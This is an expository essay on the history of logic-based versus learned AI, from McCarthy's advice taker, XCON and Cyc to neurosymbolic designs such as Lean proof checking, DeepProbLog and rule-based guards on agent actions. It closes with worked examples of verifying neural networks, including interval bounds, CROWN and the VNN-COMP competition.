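The computer scientist John McCarthy set out the logical approach at a conference in England in the late 1950s. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed the "advice taker", a program that people could improve just by telling it facts in a formal language, without needing to know how it worked inside. The program would deduce the consequences of those facts and act on them.

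In McCarthy's example, a person sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The premises include `at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)` and `at(car, home)`, and others place the home and the airport in the same county. Under one rule, people can walk between any two places inside a walkable area, and a similar rule covers driving. The home is walkable and the county is drivable. The program should therefore deduce that walking to the car and then driving leads to the airport, and that the first action is `do(go(desk, car, walking))`.

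The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected at the conference that this conclusion did not follow, because a taxi might be cheaper, the traveller might cancel the flight, and the premises did not mention time. He thought a sound argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex, and doubted that a machine holding millions of facts could pick out the relevant ones. McCarthy replied that the example was only meant to show the kinds of reasoning involved. He believed that the conceptual difficulties were already present at this small scale, and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity. Over the next few decades, Bar-Hillel proved mostly right that adding complexity would be hard.

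### Expert systems and the upkeep of rules

Symbolic AI is the approach based on explicit rules. According to "What is deep learning" in *Deep Learning with Python*, it dominated the field from the 1950s to the late 1980s and was most popular during the boom in expert systems, which are programs that encode specialists' knowledge of one subject as rules.

One of the best-known rule-based systems was R1, later renamed XCON, which worked out complete specifications for VAX computers from customers' orders. Their manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. XCON started from the order, looked for rules whose conditions held, and added their results to its working memory until the specification was complete. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 at 95–98%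 accuracy, and gives an estimate that it saved DEC $25 million a year.

According to Wright (1993), XCON's most serious drawback was the work of keeping its rules up to date. Suppose one rule puts each disk drive in the first free slot of a cabinet, and the company brings out a drive that needs two slots. Someone has to change that rule and find every other rule that counts free slots. By some estimates XCON had as many as 6,000 rules, and DEC estimated that 40–50% of its product knowledge changed each year. If the rules changed at the same rate, DEC's staff would have had to revise about ten of them every working day.

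Much of this work came from changes to DEC's catalogue, which would have caused problems for a learned system too. When a new drive went on sale, there would have been no past orders for it to learn from. XCON is therefore good evidence that large rule sets are expensive to maintain, but weaker evidence that learning would have been cheaper for this task.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build parallel computers designed for logical inference. *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) calls logic programming the project's "central working hypothesis". *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

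Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 *New York Times* story on the project's end. The project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

People who know the project well tend to blame its failures on things other than logic programming. Tick (1992), who had worked at the project's research institute, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers considered the focus on logic programming a great success and saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. The project's specialized machines had to compete with ordinary microprocessors, which were getting faster every year.

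The project moved from Prolog to a parallel language that commits to the first clause whose opening conditions succeed and does not go back to try another. In the earlier example where Ana belongs to both the payroll and audit teams, a program in such a language could commit to payroll, then fail because payroll does not own the ledger, without trying audit. Körner and colleagues think this change lost an essential part of Prolog's elegance and arguably reduced the project's impact.

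Tick and Körner's group work on logic programming, so they have some reason to defend it. Still, the project's machines lost to cheaper conventional computers, not to systems that learned from data.

### Statistics in speech and translation

Speech recognition provides much better evidence for the learning view. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) recalls a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used *hidden Markov models*, statistical models that infer a hidden sequence, such as words, from an observed one, such as sounds. The statistical methods used much more computation and won the competition.

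A statistical recognizer of this kind considers many possible word sequences W for a recorded sound A, and chooses

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(W)\,P(A \mid W).$$

The first factor is the probability that someone would say the words W at all, which developers estimate from large collections of text. The second is the probability that someone saying W would produce this sound. Suppose the sound fits "we ate I scream" slightly better than "we ate ice cream", with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002. If the ice cream sentence is 10,000 times as common, its overall score is still more than 6,000 times as high, even though nobody has written a rule about what people eat.

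Many linguists thought it made no sense to assign probabilities to sentences. Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, quotes Noam Chomsky's 1969 remark that the notion "probability of a sentence" is "an entirely useless one", and says most experts in language processing and AI agreed. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM ignored this view. In 1988 the group began building a statistical translation system from the Canadian parliament's proceedings, which exist in both English and French.

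Some researchers who had backed logic later changed their minds. In 2011, Eugene Charniak, a co-founder of Brown University's computer science department, received a lifetime award for his work in computational linguistics. Brown's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011) reports him saying that he and many others had followed a "false track" in believing that the mathematics behind the subject was based on logic.

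### Knowledge that people cannot write down

In the introduction to their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) argue that everyday life requires an immense amount of knowledge, much of it intuitive and hard to state formally. Their main example of an attempt to state it formally is Cyc, a long-running project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand in a formal language.

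Cyc once failed to understand a story about a man named Fred shaving in the morning. Its knowledge base included the fact that people contain no electrical parts, but because Fred was holding an electric razor, it inferred that "FredWhileShaving" contained some. It then generated a query about whether Fred was still a person while shaving. A new rule that objects in someone's hand are not parts of their body could fix this case. But a patient with a pacemaker would still contradict the original fact, and someone has to notice each such problem before it can be fixed.

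Goodfellow and colleagues say that no project of this kind has led to a major success. They conclude that machine learning is "the only viable approach to building AI systems" for complicated real-world environments.

The argument is strong for common sense, where nobody has a full list of the facts. It is much weaker for rules that people made themselves, such as a company's access policy, because someone has already written those down. Goodfellow and colleagues are also discussing only how to build a system, but verifying one raises a related problem. Anyone who cannot list what a sensible assistant should know will also struggle to write a complete specification of sensible answers.

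### Perception without definitions

Seeing and hearing are even harder to describe in rules. Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction* gives the example of a program that listens to raw audio and decides whether someone has said "Alexa". People recognize the word easily, but nobody knows how to write a rule for doing so. Programmers can instead train a system on thousands of labelled recordings.

Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about finding cars in photographs. A car's wheels have a simple shape, but shadows, glare or a fender can change their pixels almost completely. A deep neural network instead learns a series of descriptions. Its first layer might detect edges, the next might combine them into corners and contours, and a later one might combine those into parts of objects.

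Early researchers could avoid the problem by simplifying the scene. Belle, in *On the relevance of logic for AI*, quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski on "blocks world", where every object was a rectangular solid with the same paint under fixed lighting. Programs written for it did not scale up to real scenes. Belle defends logic in AI and expects it to work best when combined with learning, but does not propose going back to hand-written vision programs.

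The difficulty of defining what objects look like is probably the best argument against building AI from rules, and it also limits what engineers can verify. To prove that a car's camera system detects every pedestrian, they would first need a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. If they could write that, they would have little need for a learned detector. But some useful properties need no such definition. For example, engineers can state exactly that changing one pixel never changes the label, without defining the objects being labeled.

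### Noisy and conflicting information

Classical logic is also poorly suited to unreliable information. Suppose one sensor reports that a door is open, another reports that it is closed, and a program adds both reports to its premises. The premises cannot all be true together, so by the definition of entailment they entail every statement, including unrelated ones. A statistical system can instead treat each report as evidence and estimate which is more likely to be wrong.

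Belle replies that this objection treats classical logic as the only kind. For decades, researchers have studied how to attach probabilities to logical statements. In the document example, the rule can remain a logical rule while only the facts are uncertain. Suppose the probability that Ana is in the audit team is 0.9, and the probability that the team owns the ledger is 0.8. If these are independent and Ana has no other way to get access, the rule gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 that she may read the ledger.

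This answers the claim that logic cannot handle probability, but someone still has to supply the numbers. These usually come from data, so learning also has a large role.

Noise is much less of a problem for verification, because the text of a program and the numbers inside a trained model are known exactly, even if the inputs are messy. A proof can show that an alarm will sound whenever either sensor reports an open door, but not that the sensors are working, so engineers still have to test them.

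### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in *reinforcement learning*, in which systems learn by trial and error, makes a broader argument. Sutton claims that a pattern has repeated itself throughout 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system.
2. This helps in the short term and is satisfying for them.
3. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
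4. A breakthrough comes from a general method that uses much more computation.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A typical project lasts only a few years, so researchers treat the available computing power as fixed and try to make up for its limits with their expertise. Over a slightly longer period, far more becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that rely on expertise.

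Sutton's first example is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded at Go. Sutton describes a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. Vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges or other hand-designed features, while modern neural networks build in only a few general assumptions about images.

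Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about encoded human knowledge, which is not quite the same as logic. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computation grows, search and learning. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program he cites, relied on search and made little use of learning. A SAT solver is also a general search method, and it contains no expert knowledge about the problem it is given, so it fits Sutton's advice quite well.

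The games also depended on exact rules. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a very short list of formal rules describes chess completely. Programmers wrote down the legal moves and what counted as a win, and left computation to work out how to play well. Similarly, in formal verification, people can write a specification and have a machine search for the proof. On this reading, Sutton's essay supports automating proof and gives no reason to stop requiring it.

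Sutton's evidence is also limited to four fields in which researchers could generate games or collect recordings and images in huge numbers. He says little about tasks with few examples or tasks where a single wrong answer is unacceptable.

### Learned systems in late 2026

Language models have since strengthened the case for learning. They can translate, summarize, write programs and work through mathematical problems in ordinary language without calling a symbolic engine. They also do much of what McCarthy wanted from the advice taker. A user can describe a desk, a car and a flight to one and get a plan. The response can also include Bar-Hillel's questions about taxis and departure times, although nobody wrote rules for them.

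Systems that learn from data can now do research on logic itself, including refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Researchers in the logical tradition once expected this kind of abstract reasoning to come from explicit rules.

Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both backed their results with machine-checked proofs. Learning had replaced hand-written rules for discovering the algorithms, but the companies still used formal logic to check them, and there was more to check because the learned systems were more capable.

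Most language model answers come with no such proof, and none of the arguments for learning from data helps an auditor who has to check a trained access model.

### The argument about teaching

In October 2023, a professor commenting on a draft of CS2023 argued that what students learn should change because learned systems have replaced hand-written ones. CS2023 is the set of computer science curriculum guidelines that the ACM and two other professional bodies published in January 2024. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* records the comment and the response of the subcommittee in charge of the AI section.

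The professor, who had taught for a decade and worked on AI in companies for five years, called the draft "very archaic". Almost everything was now deep learning, the professor wrote, and a student who followed this curriculum could not get a job in AI or a place in a PhD program. The professor would have kept one course on search and other older techniques, and wanted a core course in experimental design, hypothesis testing and statistics because deep learning is an experimental science. The professor also asked for material on running AI systems in production and detecting bias in models.

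The subcommittee replied that the guidelines set out only a minimum. They already required students to learn about data, the evaluation of machine learning, and deep learning, alongside the older techniques. Students who wanted a career in AI or a research degree would be expected to take further electives.

The reply answers much of the complaint, because a core for every computing graduate does not have to prepare each of them for a specialist job. It does not settle which topics belong in that core. The professor gave no hiring figures, and the comment never mentions logic by name. The history of speech and translation gives good support to the comment's request for more statistics. That history is a poorer guide to whether students should learn to write a specification or check a program, since the statistical methods won as ways of building systems.

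Several other reviewers wanted more on *constraint satisfaction*, which means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in a Sudoku puzzle or a university timetable. It is closely related to SAT solving. One reviewer argued that it had been the main source of industrial AI applications from the mid-1990s to the late 2000s. Another found 53 papers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with "constraint satisfaction" in the title, and only one with "beam search", a technique that the draft recommended to students specializing in AI. The subcommittee added constraint satisfaction to the topics for those students. It also accepted a request for more on how generative models work. It gave every student an extra hour on AI's applications and social impact to make room for this material and for ethics.

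## The view that learned models and logic should work together

A trained model can read a letter from an employee who has changed teams, and a logic program can apply the company's access policy to that employee exactly. Many tasks need both abilities. A third group of researchers therefore builds *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine a learned model with explicit logical rules or inference.

### The case for combining them

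In the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Belle replies to the view that AI needs "neural approaches and nothing else". That view is appealing partly because brains reason using neurons. Belle answers that people developed number theory and built computers while knowing little about neurons, and that nobody would build a replica of a brain to calculate taxes. Belle also argues that nobody can test a system for an ability such as deduction without first defining it, and that logic provides the definition.

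Logic also lets developers state a rule directly. Belle cites several experiments in which this was much more effective than leaving the network to find the rule in the training data. Learning can supply facts and rules that nobody has written down. For example, a model could extract the fact `member(ana, payroll)` from an email, or propose a general rule that fits past access decisions.

Belle argues in part that language models reason unreliably, but the examples include o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. The argument about definitions is less dated, because a company with a nearly perfect model would still need to define what counts as a correct answer before it could check the model's answers.

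Belle quotes Henry Kautz's stronger claim that a language model with reasoning tools such as SAT solvers is enough for "true artificial intelligence". Belle is more cautious and expects the best combination to vary with the task. Four designs for combining learned models with logic are common.

### A model proposes and a checker decides

In the first design, a language model writes a proof and a proof assistant checks it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) illustrates this with a tiny theorem in Lean:

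```
theorem symmetry_example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
```

The theorem is that for any natural numbers a and b, if a = b then b = a. The letter h names the assumption. A proof attempt might go like this:

1. Lean displays the current state of the proof, which consists of a, b, the assumption `a = b` and the goal `b = a`.
2. The model proposes the step `exact h`, which offers the assumption as a proof of the goal.
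3. Lean rejects the step, because `a = b` and `b = a` are different statements, and returns an error message.
4. The model proposes `exact h.symm`, which swaps the two sides of the assumption. No goals remain, and Lean's small trusted kernel checks the finished proof.

Longer proofs work the same way, but the model also has to break the problem into parts and find useful results in Lean's large mathematical library. A bad proposal wastes time but cannot make Lean accept a false theorem, so the accepted proofs are reliable even if the model often makes mistakes.

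*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems in Lean by trial and error. AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

By October 2026 such special training was no longer necessary. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that uses an off-the-shelf model and proves 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate mathematics competition. The system also proves or refutes 597 of 600 verification conditions, which are formulas about programs, of the kind that Dafny sends to its SMT solver. A refutation tells the programmer that the program, its specification or an invariant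 is wrong.

This design needs a formal statement to check. It suits theorems and programs, but cannot establish that a condolence letter is tactful.

### A model translates and a solver answers

In the second design, the model translates a question into logic and a conventional program does the reasoning. Belle cites a 2024 study by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, in which a language model converted planning problems from ordinary language into a notation called STRIPS and a separate planner solved them.

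McCarthy's traveller, who wants to get from a desk at home to the airport, shows how this works. The model reads the request and writes down the starting facts, `at(me, desk)` and `at(car, home)`, and the goal, `at(me, car)` and `at(car, airport)`. It also describes the available actions:

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the car | `at(me, desk)`, `at(car, home)` | `at(me, car)` | `at(me, desk)` |
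| Drive to the airport | `at(me, car)`, `at(car, home)` | `at(car, airport)` | `at(car, home)` |

The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. The traveller cannot drive at first because they are not at the car, so the plan is to walk to the car and then drive. The model turns the plan back into ordinary language.

STRIPS also deals with a difficulty that troubled early logicians. Belle gives the example of a box that is painted blue and then pushed. People assume that the box is still blue, but in classical logic this does not follow without a premise that pushing leaves colour unchanged. Writing such premises for every action and property would take far too long. STRIPS instead assumes that an action changes only the facts in its description.

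A current language model could plan this trip without help. A planner is more likely to help with a problem such as scheduling 50 delivery vans, where overlooking one condition can ruin the plan. A planner can also prove that no plan exists, if the number of possible states is finite and it has searched them all.

### A logic program uses a network's probabilities

The third design is for problems where the rules are clear but the facts come from images, sounds or other unclear evidence. It grew out of *probabilistic logic programming*, in which each fact can have a probability, such as the 0.9 probability in the earlier example that Ana belonged to the audit team. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extended a language of this kind so that a neural network could supply the probabilities.

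Their best-known example adds two handwritten digits. The programmer writes one rule:

```
addition(X, Y, Sum) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Sum is A + B.
```

X and Y are images. The rule defines the sum, and a neural network handles `digit` by giving each possible reading of an image a probability. Suppose the network reads the first image as 3 (probability 0.8) or 5 (0.2), and the second as 4 (0.7) or 2 (0.3). The program finds the probability that the digits sum to 7 as follows:

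1. It finds every pair of readings that gives 7. There are two, 3 + 4 and 5 + 2.
2. It multiplies the probabilities within each pair, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.
3. It adds the results, which gives 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

The other possible sums are 5, with probability 0.24, and 9, with probability 0.14. The program's best answer is therefore 7.

Adding the two results is correct only because the two pairs cannot both be right. Manhaeve and colleagues also discuss an alarm that goes off if there is a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2). The probability that it goes off is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, not 0.3, because simple addition counts twice the cases where both happen. To avoid double counting, DeepProbLog first compiles the formula for a query into a form whose alternatives never overlap.

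The program can also train the network that reads the digits. Each training example consists of two images and their correct sum, and nobody labels the individual digits. Suppose the correct sum for the images above is 5. With these readings, only 3 + 2 gives 5, so the program assigns the right answer a probability of just

$$P(5) = P(\text{first is } 3) \times P(\text{second is } 2) = 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24.$$

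Training should raise P(5). A small increase in the probability that the second image is a 2 raises P(5) by 0.8 times that amount, while the same increase in the probability that the first image is a 3 raises P(5) by only 0.3 times that amount. These rates form the *gradient*, which the program calculates along with the probability and passes back to the network. The standard training method for neural networks then uses the gradient to adjust the network's internal numbers. The second image gets the stronger correction, as it should, because the network had probably misread it. After training on thousands of such pairs, the network can read single digits.

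Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that had to choose one of the 19 possible sums directly. DeepProbLog learned faster and was more accurate. It could also add longer numbers without further training, because the rules of addition stay the same.

Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, compared building a logical rule into a system, so that every answer passes through it, with using the rule only during training, to penalize the network for breaking it. On sums of two four-digit numbers, the best systems with a built-in rule were right about 92% of the time. Networks trained with penalties were right 1% of the time or less, as was a network with no rule. With a built-in rule, the network only has to learn to read the digits, whereas a penalized network has to learn the whole task.

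A built-in addition rule guarantees a correct sum only if the network reads the digits correctly. In another test by Derkinderen and colleagues, accuracy on sums of two ten-digit numbers was 85%. Each sum involves 20 images of digits, so a network that reads each digit correctly about 99.2% of the time would produce roughly this result.

The rule may also fail to determine what the network should learn. A Sudoku grid is valid if no digit repeats in a row, column or box, so a valid grid stays valid when all its 1s and 2s are swapped. Derkinderen and colleagues note that a network trained only on whether grids are valid may therefore assign the wrong digits to the images.

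### Rules limit what an agent may do

The fourth design is for AI agents, which take actions such as filling in forms or sending files. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that helps a woman named Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The agent's context, the text it works from, still contains the record of the successful check, but that check was of the old draft.

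Alglave and Cousot place a guard between the agent's proposals and the outside world. Before allowing an action, the guard checks four things:

1. **The claim.** The accepted rules, the sources and the messages in the agent's context must support what the agent asserts, such as that the draft is ready.
2. **The evidence.** It must be current, so a check of the old draft does not count for the new one.
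3. **The authority.** Oma must have permitted this action.
4. **The effect.** The action must change only what the policy allows.

A much simplified version in Prolog might look like this:

```
may_submit(Draft) :-
    current_version(Draft, V), passed_check(V), permitted(V).
```

Suppose version 1 passed the check and Oma's edit creates version 2. The query `may_submit(draft)` now fails, because the program contains no fact `passed_check(2)`. It succeeds only after version 2 has passed a check and Oma has permitted its submission.

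The guard can also handle conflicting information. For each claim, it records whether the evidence supports it, refutes it, does both or does neither. If one service accepts Oma's photograph and another rejects it, the claim that the photograph is suitable has the status "both". Unlike a contradiction in classical logic, which implies every claim, this conflict affects only the photograph and whatever depends on it. The guard does not treat an unsettled claim as a reason to act.

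A guard can use only the information it receives. Suppose the photograph service reports an image's size but not its age, and the rules require a recent photograph. The guard then cannot distinguish a recent photograph from an old one of the same size. If it must never allow a forbidden submission, it has to refuse both, including the valid one. Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard can accept exactly the valid cases only if the information it receives distinguishes them from the forbidden ones.

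This design is attractive because the rules lie outside the learned model. A mistaken or manipulated model may propose a forbidden action, but the guard will block it if the rules are right and the action has to go through the guard. Alglave and Cousot checked parts of their theory in Lean and with an SMT solver, and wrote a small program that runs the passport example. That program is a prototype, but AWS's authorization engine already applies explicit rules on a very large scale.

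### Cost, hand-written rules and wrong translations

The objection about computing time applies mainly to the third design. *DeepProofLog* (2025) identifies the underlying problem as *weighted model counting*, which means adding up the weights of all the combinations of truth values that satisfy a formula. An exact counter has to account for every such combination, whereas a SAT solver can stop at the first. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. In Derkinderen and colleagues' tests on a graphics processor, the time per query rose almost 100,000-fold, from less than a millionth of a second for one-digit numbers to about a twentieth of a second for four-digit numbers.

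Developers have found several ways to reduce this computing time. In tests by its developers, DeepLog on a GPU was nearly 900 times as fast as the original DeepProbLog on three-digit numbers. *XLOG* (2026) describes another engine that runs logical inference on GPUs, and *DPNL* (2026) proposes a method that avoids working through every combination where it can.

Derkinderen and colleagues saved the most time with a better program, which adds numbers column by column, carrying digits as needed. With this program, ten-digit numbers took only about 18% longer than one-digit numbers. But the researchers point out that such shortcuts do not exist for every problem, so exact inference will remain too slow for some.

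A second objection is that people still have to write the rules, and writing rules by hand made expert systems and Cyc so expensive. For example, a programmer wrote the addition rule, and Alglave and Cousot leave it to whoever builds the application to supply the passport rules, the meanings of messages and the policy.

One reply is to let a network fill gaps in a program. Manhaeve and colleagues wrote a sorting program but left a network to learn when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two numbers, the completed program sorted lists of 64 without error. Language models can also write formal statements. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* describes an automated process that produced 11,533 candidate specifications for 2,045 programs. These methods reduce the work, but someone had to design the sorting program around the gap, and a candidate specification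 may not describe what people want.

How much this objection matters depends on the task. A passport office has already written its rules, so developers only have to formalize them and keep them up to date. Nobody has written a complete set of rules for common sense, and none of the four designs supplies one.

Wrong translations are probably the most serious problem for the second design. Suppose the traveller mentions that the car is at a repair shop, but the model still writes `at(car, home)`. The planner will produce a valid plan for the wrong situation. The same problem affects the first design whenever a model writes the statement as well as the proof. *AIProver* (2026), which concerns translating mathematical research into Lean, therefore uses Lean to check the formal text and a separate judge to decide whether it is faithful to the original, including whether the proof follows the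 same strategy without adding assumptions.

A prover can catch some bad translations by refuting them, but it won't catch one that is true and weaker than intended. Spotting that kind of error takes some knowledge of logic, even if machines find all the proofs.

### What this view implies for teaching

The AI chapter of CS2023, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes a "slight reduction" in the teaching of symbolic methods to make room for learned representations. It supports keeping some symbolic material because symbolic methods can do things that other methods cannot, people use them in practice, and they give students a broad education. The chapter adds that newer neurosymbolic systems use both kinds of representation.

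Eaton and Epstein, who both served on the subcommittee that wrote the chapter, give interpretability as a further reason in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*. They say that symbolic approaches help people understand how a system reaches its results. They also expect neurosymbolic methods to receive more attention in future. When the subcommittee asked members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about a late draft, the responses included complaints both that it looked archaic and that it gave too little space to classical techniques.

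The subcommittee gives these reasons briefly, without evidence about graduates or employers. Breadth is the weakest reason, since it could justify almost any subject. Interpretability is stronger because it matters to anyone who audits a system.

The chapter makes logic programming optional but requires every student to learn to turn a problem in ordinary language into a symbolic or logical representation. In the second design, a language model does this translation, and a person who has practised it is better able to notice the model's mistakes.

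Valmari and Halttunen also tentatively suggest that students learning logic spend less time on *proof calculi*, formal systems of rules for deriving one sentence from another, and more on expressing properties precisely. In their example, a student might specify a program that sorts a list of numbers by requiring that no number in the output is larger than the next. But a program that replaces every number with the first one also meets this specification.

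The student might then add that every value in the input must appear in the output, and vice versa. This still allows a program to turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2. A correct specification also requires a one-to-one matching between the positions in the two lists, with equal numbers at matched positions. It is easy to state that such a matching exists using *second-order logic*, where "there is" and "for every" can apply to functions and relations as well as to individual things. First-order logic has no direct way to state this.

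Another example is reachability, such as whether a chain of deputies connects Carl to Ana. First-order logic cannot define it without a stronger theory, but second-order logic can. Two recursive Datalog rules can define it too, so a short course in logic programming might serve the same purpose.

Valmari and Halttunen also recommend logics with a third truth value, "undefined". Programmers often write conditions such as `i < n && A[i] < x`, which checks that position i exists in a list before reading the number there. In ordinary logic, "p and q" means the same as "q and p", but swapping the two halves of this condition could make the program read beyond the end of the list. A third truth value lets the logic represent this difference.

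Valmari and Halttunen base these proposals on worked examples and their judgement as teachers, and do not test them on students. Now that AI systems find many proofs, universities have another reason to concentrate on what a formal statement means. Valmari and Halttunen still want students to write rigorous arguments in the usual mathematical mixture of words and symbols, which they consider necessary preparation for any later work with formal tools.

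## Can the behaviour of a learned system be proved?

A trained neural network is an exact mathematical function, although it contains no written rules for an auditor to read. Once training has fixed its internal numbers, the same input always gives the same result, apart from any randomness that developers add on purpose. People who think reliable systems need proof therefore hope to verify a network as they would any other program. People who think learning has replaced logic doubt that this will achieve much, because developers mostly train networks for tasks that nobody can specify. How much can be proved depends on the size of the network and on whether the property being proved concerns only the network or also the world around it.

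### Stating a property of a network

A specification for a network has the same two parts as a Hoare triple. The precondition describes a region X of inputs, and the postcondition describes a set S of acceptable outputs. A network f meets the specification if

$$f(x) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

The most widely studied property is *local robustness*. For a photograph that a network correctly labels as a stop sign, X contains every image whose pixels each differ from the photograph's by at most some small amount, and S contains the outputs in which "stop sign" has the highest score. A proof shows that no change of this size can alter the label. The property uses one labelled photograph instead of a definition of a stop sign, so the proof does not cover a photograph of the same sign from another angle.

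Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that verifiers usually work by refutation, as SAT solvers do. They look for a counterexample, here an input in X whose output lies outside S. If none exists, the property holds.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1. Its two hidden neurons use *ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0:

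$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

If x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, then h₁ = 0.7, h₂ = 0 and y = 0.7. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The cheapest method, *interval bound propagation*, carries a range of possible values through the network:

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is largest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and smallest the other way round, so it lies between −1 and 1. The same is true of x₂ − x₁.
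2. ReLU removes the negative part, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

An upper bound of 2 is not enough to prove that y is at most 1.5, even though the property is true. The two hidden neurons can never both be positive, since x₁ cannot be both larger and smaller than x₂. The third step added their separate maximums as if both could occur at once.

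Interval bounds are sound, meaning that any property they prove is true, because the actual output always lies inside the calculated range. They are also incomplete, so the method returns "unknown" for some true properties.

*Branch and bound* makes the method complete by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. Here the verifier can split on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- **If x₁ is at least x₂**, then x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 1, and x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 0. So h₁ is at most 1, h₂ is 0, and y is at most 1.
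- **If x₁ is less than x₂**, the two neurons swap roles, and y is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds. Splitting the inputs also proves it, since halving each input's range gives four boxes, and plain interval bounds give y ≤ 1 in all four. If the property had been y ≤ 0.9, splitting would never have proved it, and the verifier would eventually have found a counterexample such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

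Splitting can produce too many cases to check, because each ReLU neuron whose sign is undecided can double the number. With 300 such neurons, there could be about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which researchers proved by translating 3-SAT into the verification problem.

Good verifiers therefore try to find tighter bounds before they split. One method, CROWN, replaces each ReLU with straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

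$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the small network, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x₁ and x₂ cancel, which gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. They cancel because the bounds are still formulas in the original inputs, whereas interval propagation keeps only numbers.

The leading verifiers use a graphics processor (GPU) to calculate linear bounds, split a case into smaller ones when its bounds are too loose, and work on thousands of cases at once. One of them, NeuralSAT, also applies conflict-driven clause learning to combinations of neuron states.

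### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver that could handle ReLU networks. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is selected. One property they checked is that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the "clear of conflict" advisory must not be selected.

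These properties suit verification well because engineers can describe the dangerous situations with five numbers. Even so, the original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The same networks now serve as a routine test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, with a limit of 116 seconds per property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of the latest round. Its problems included the following:

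| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable | About 30 seconds on average |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The turn advice is suitable for the situation | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A change of 1/255 in every pixel does not alter the label | 100 seconds |
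| Power-grid model | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted power flows come close to obeying physical limits | 10 minutes on average |
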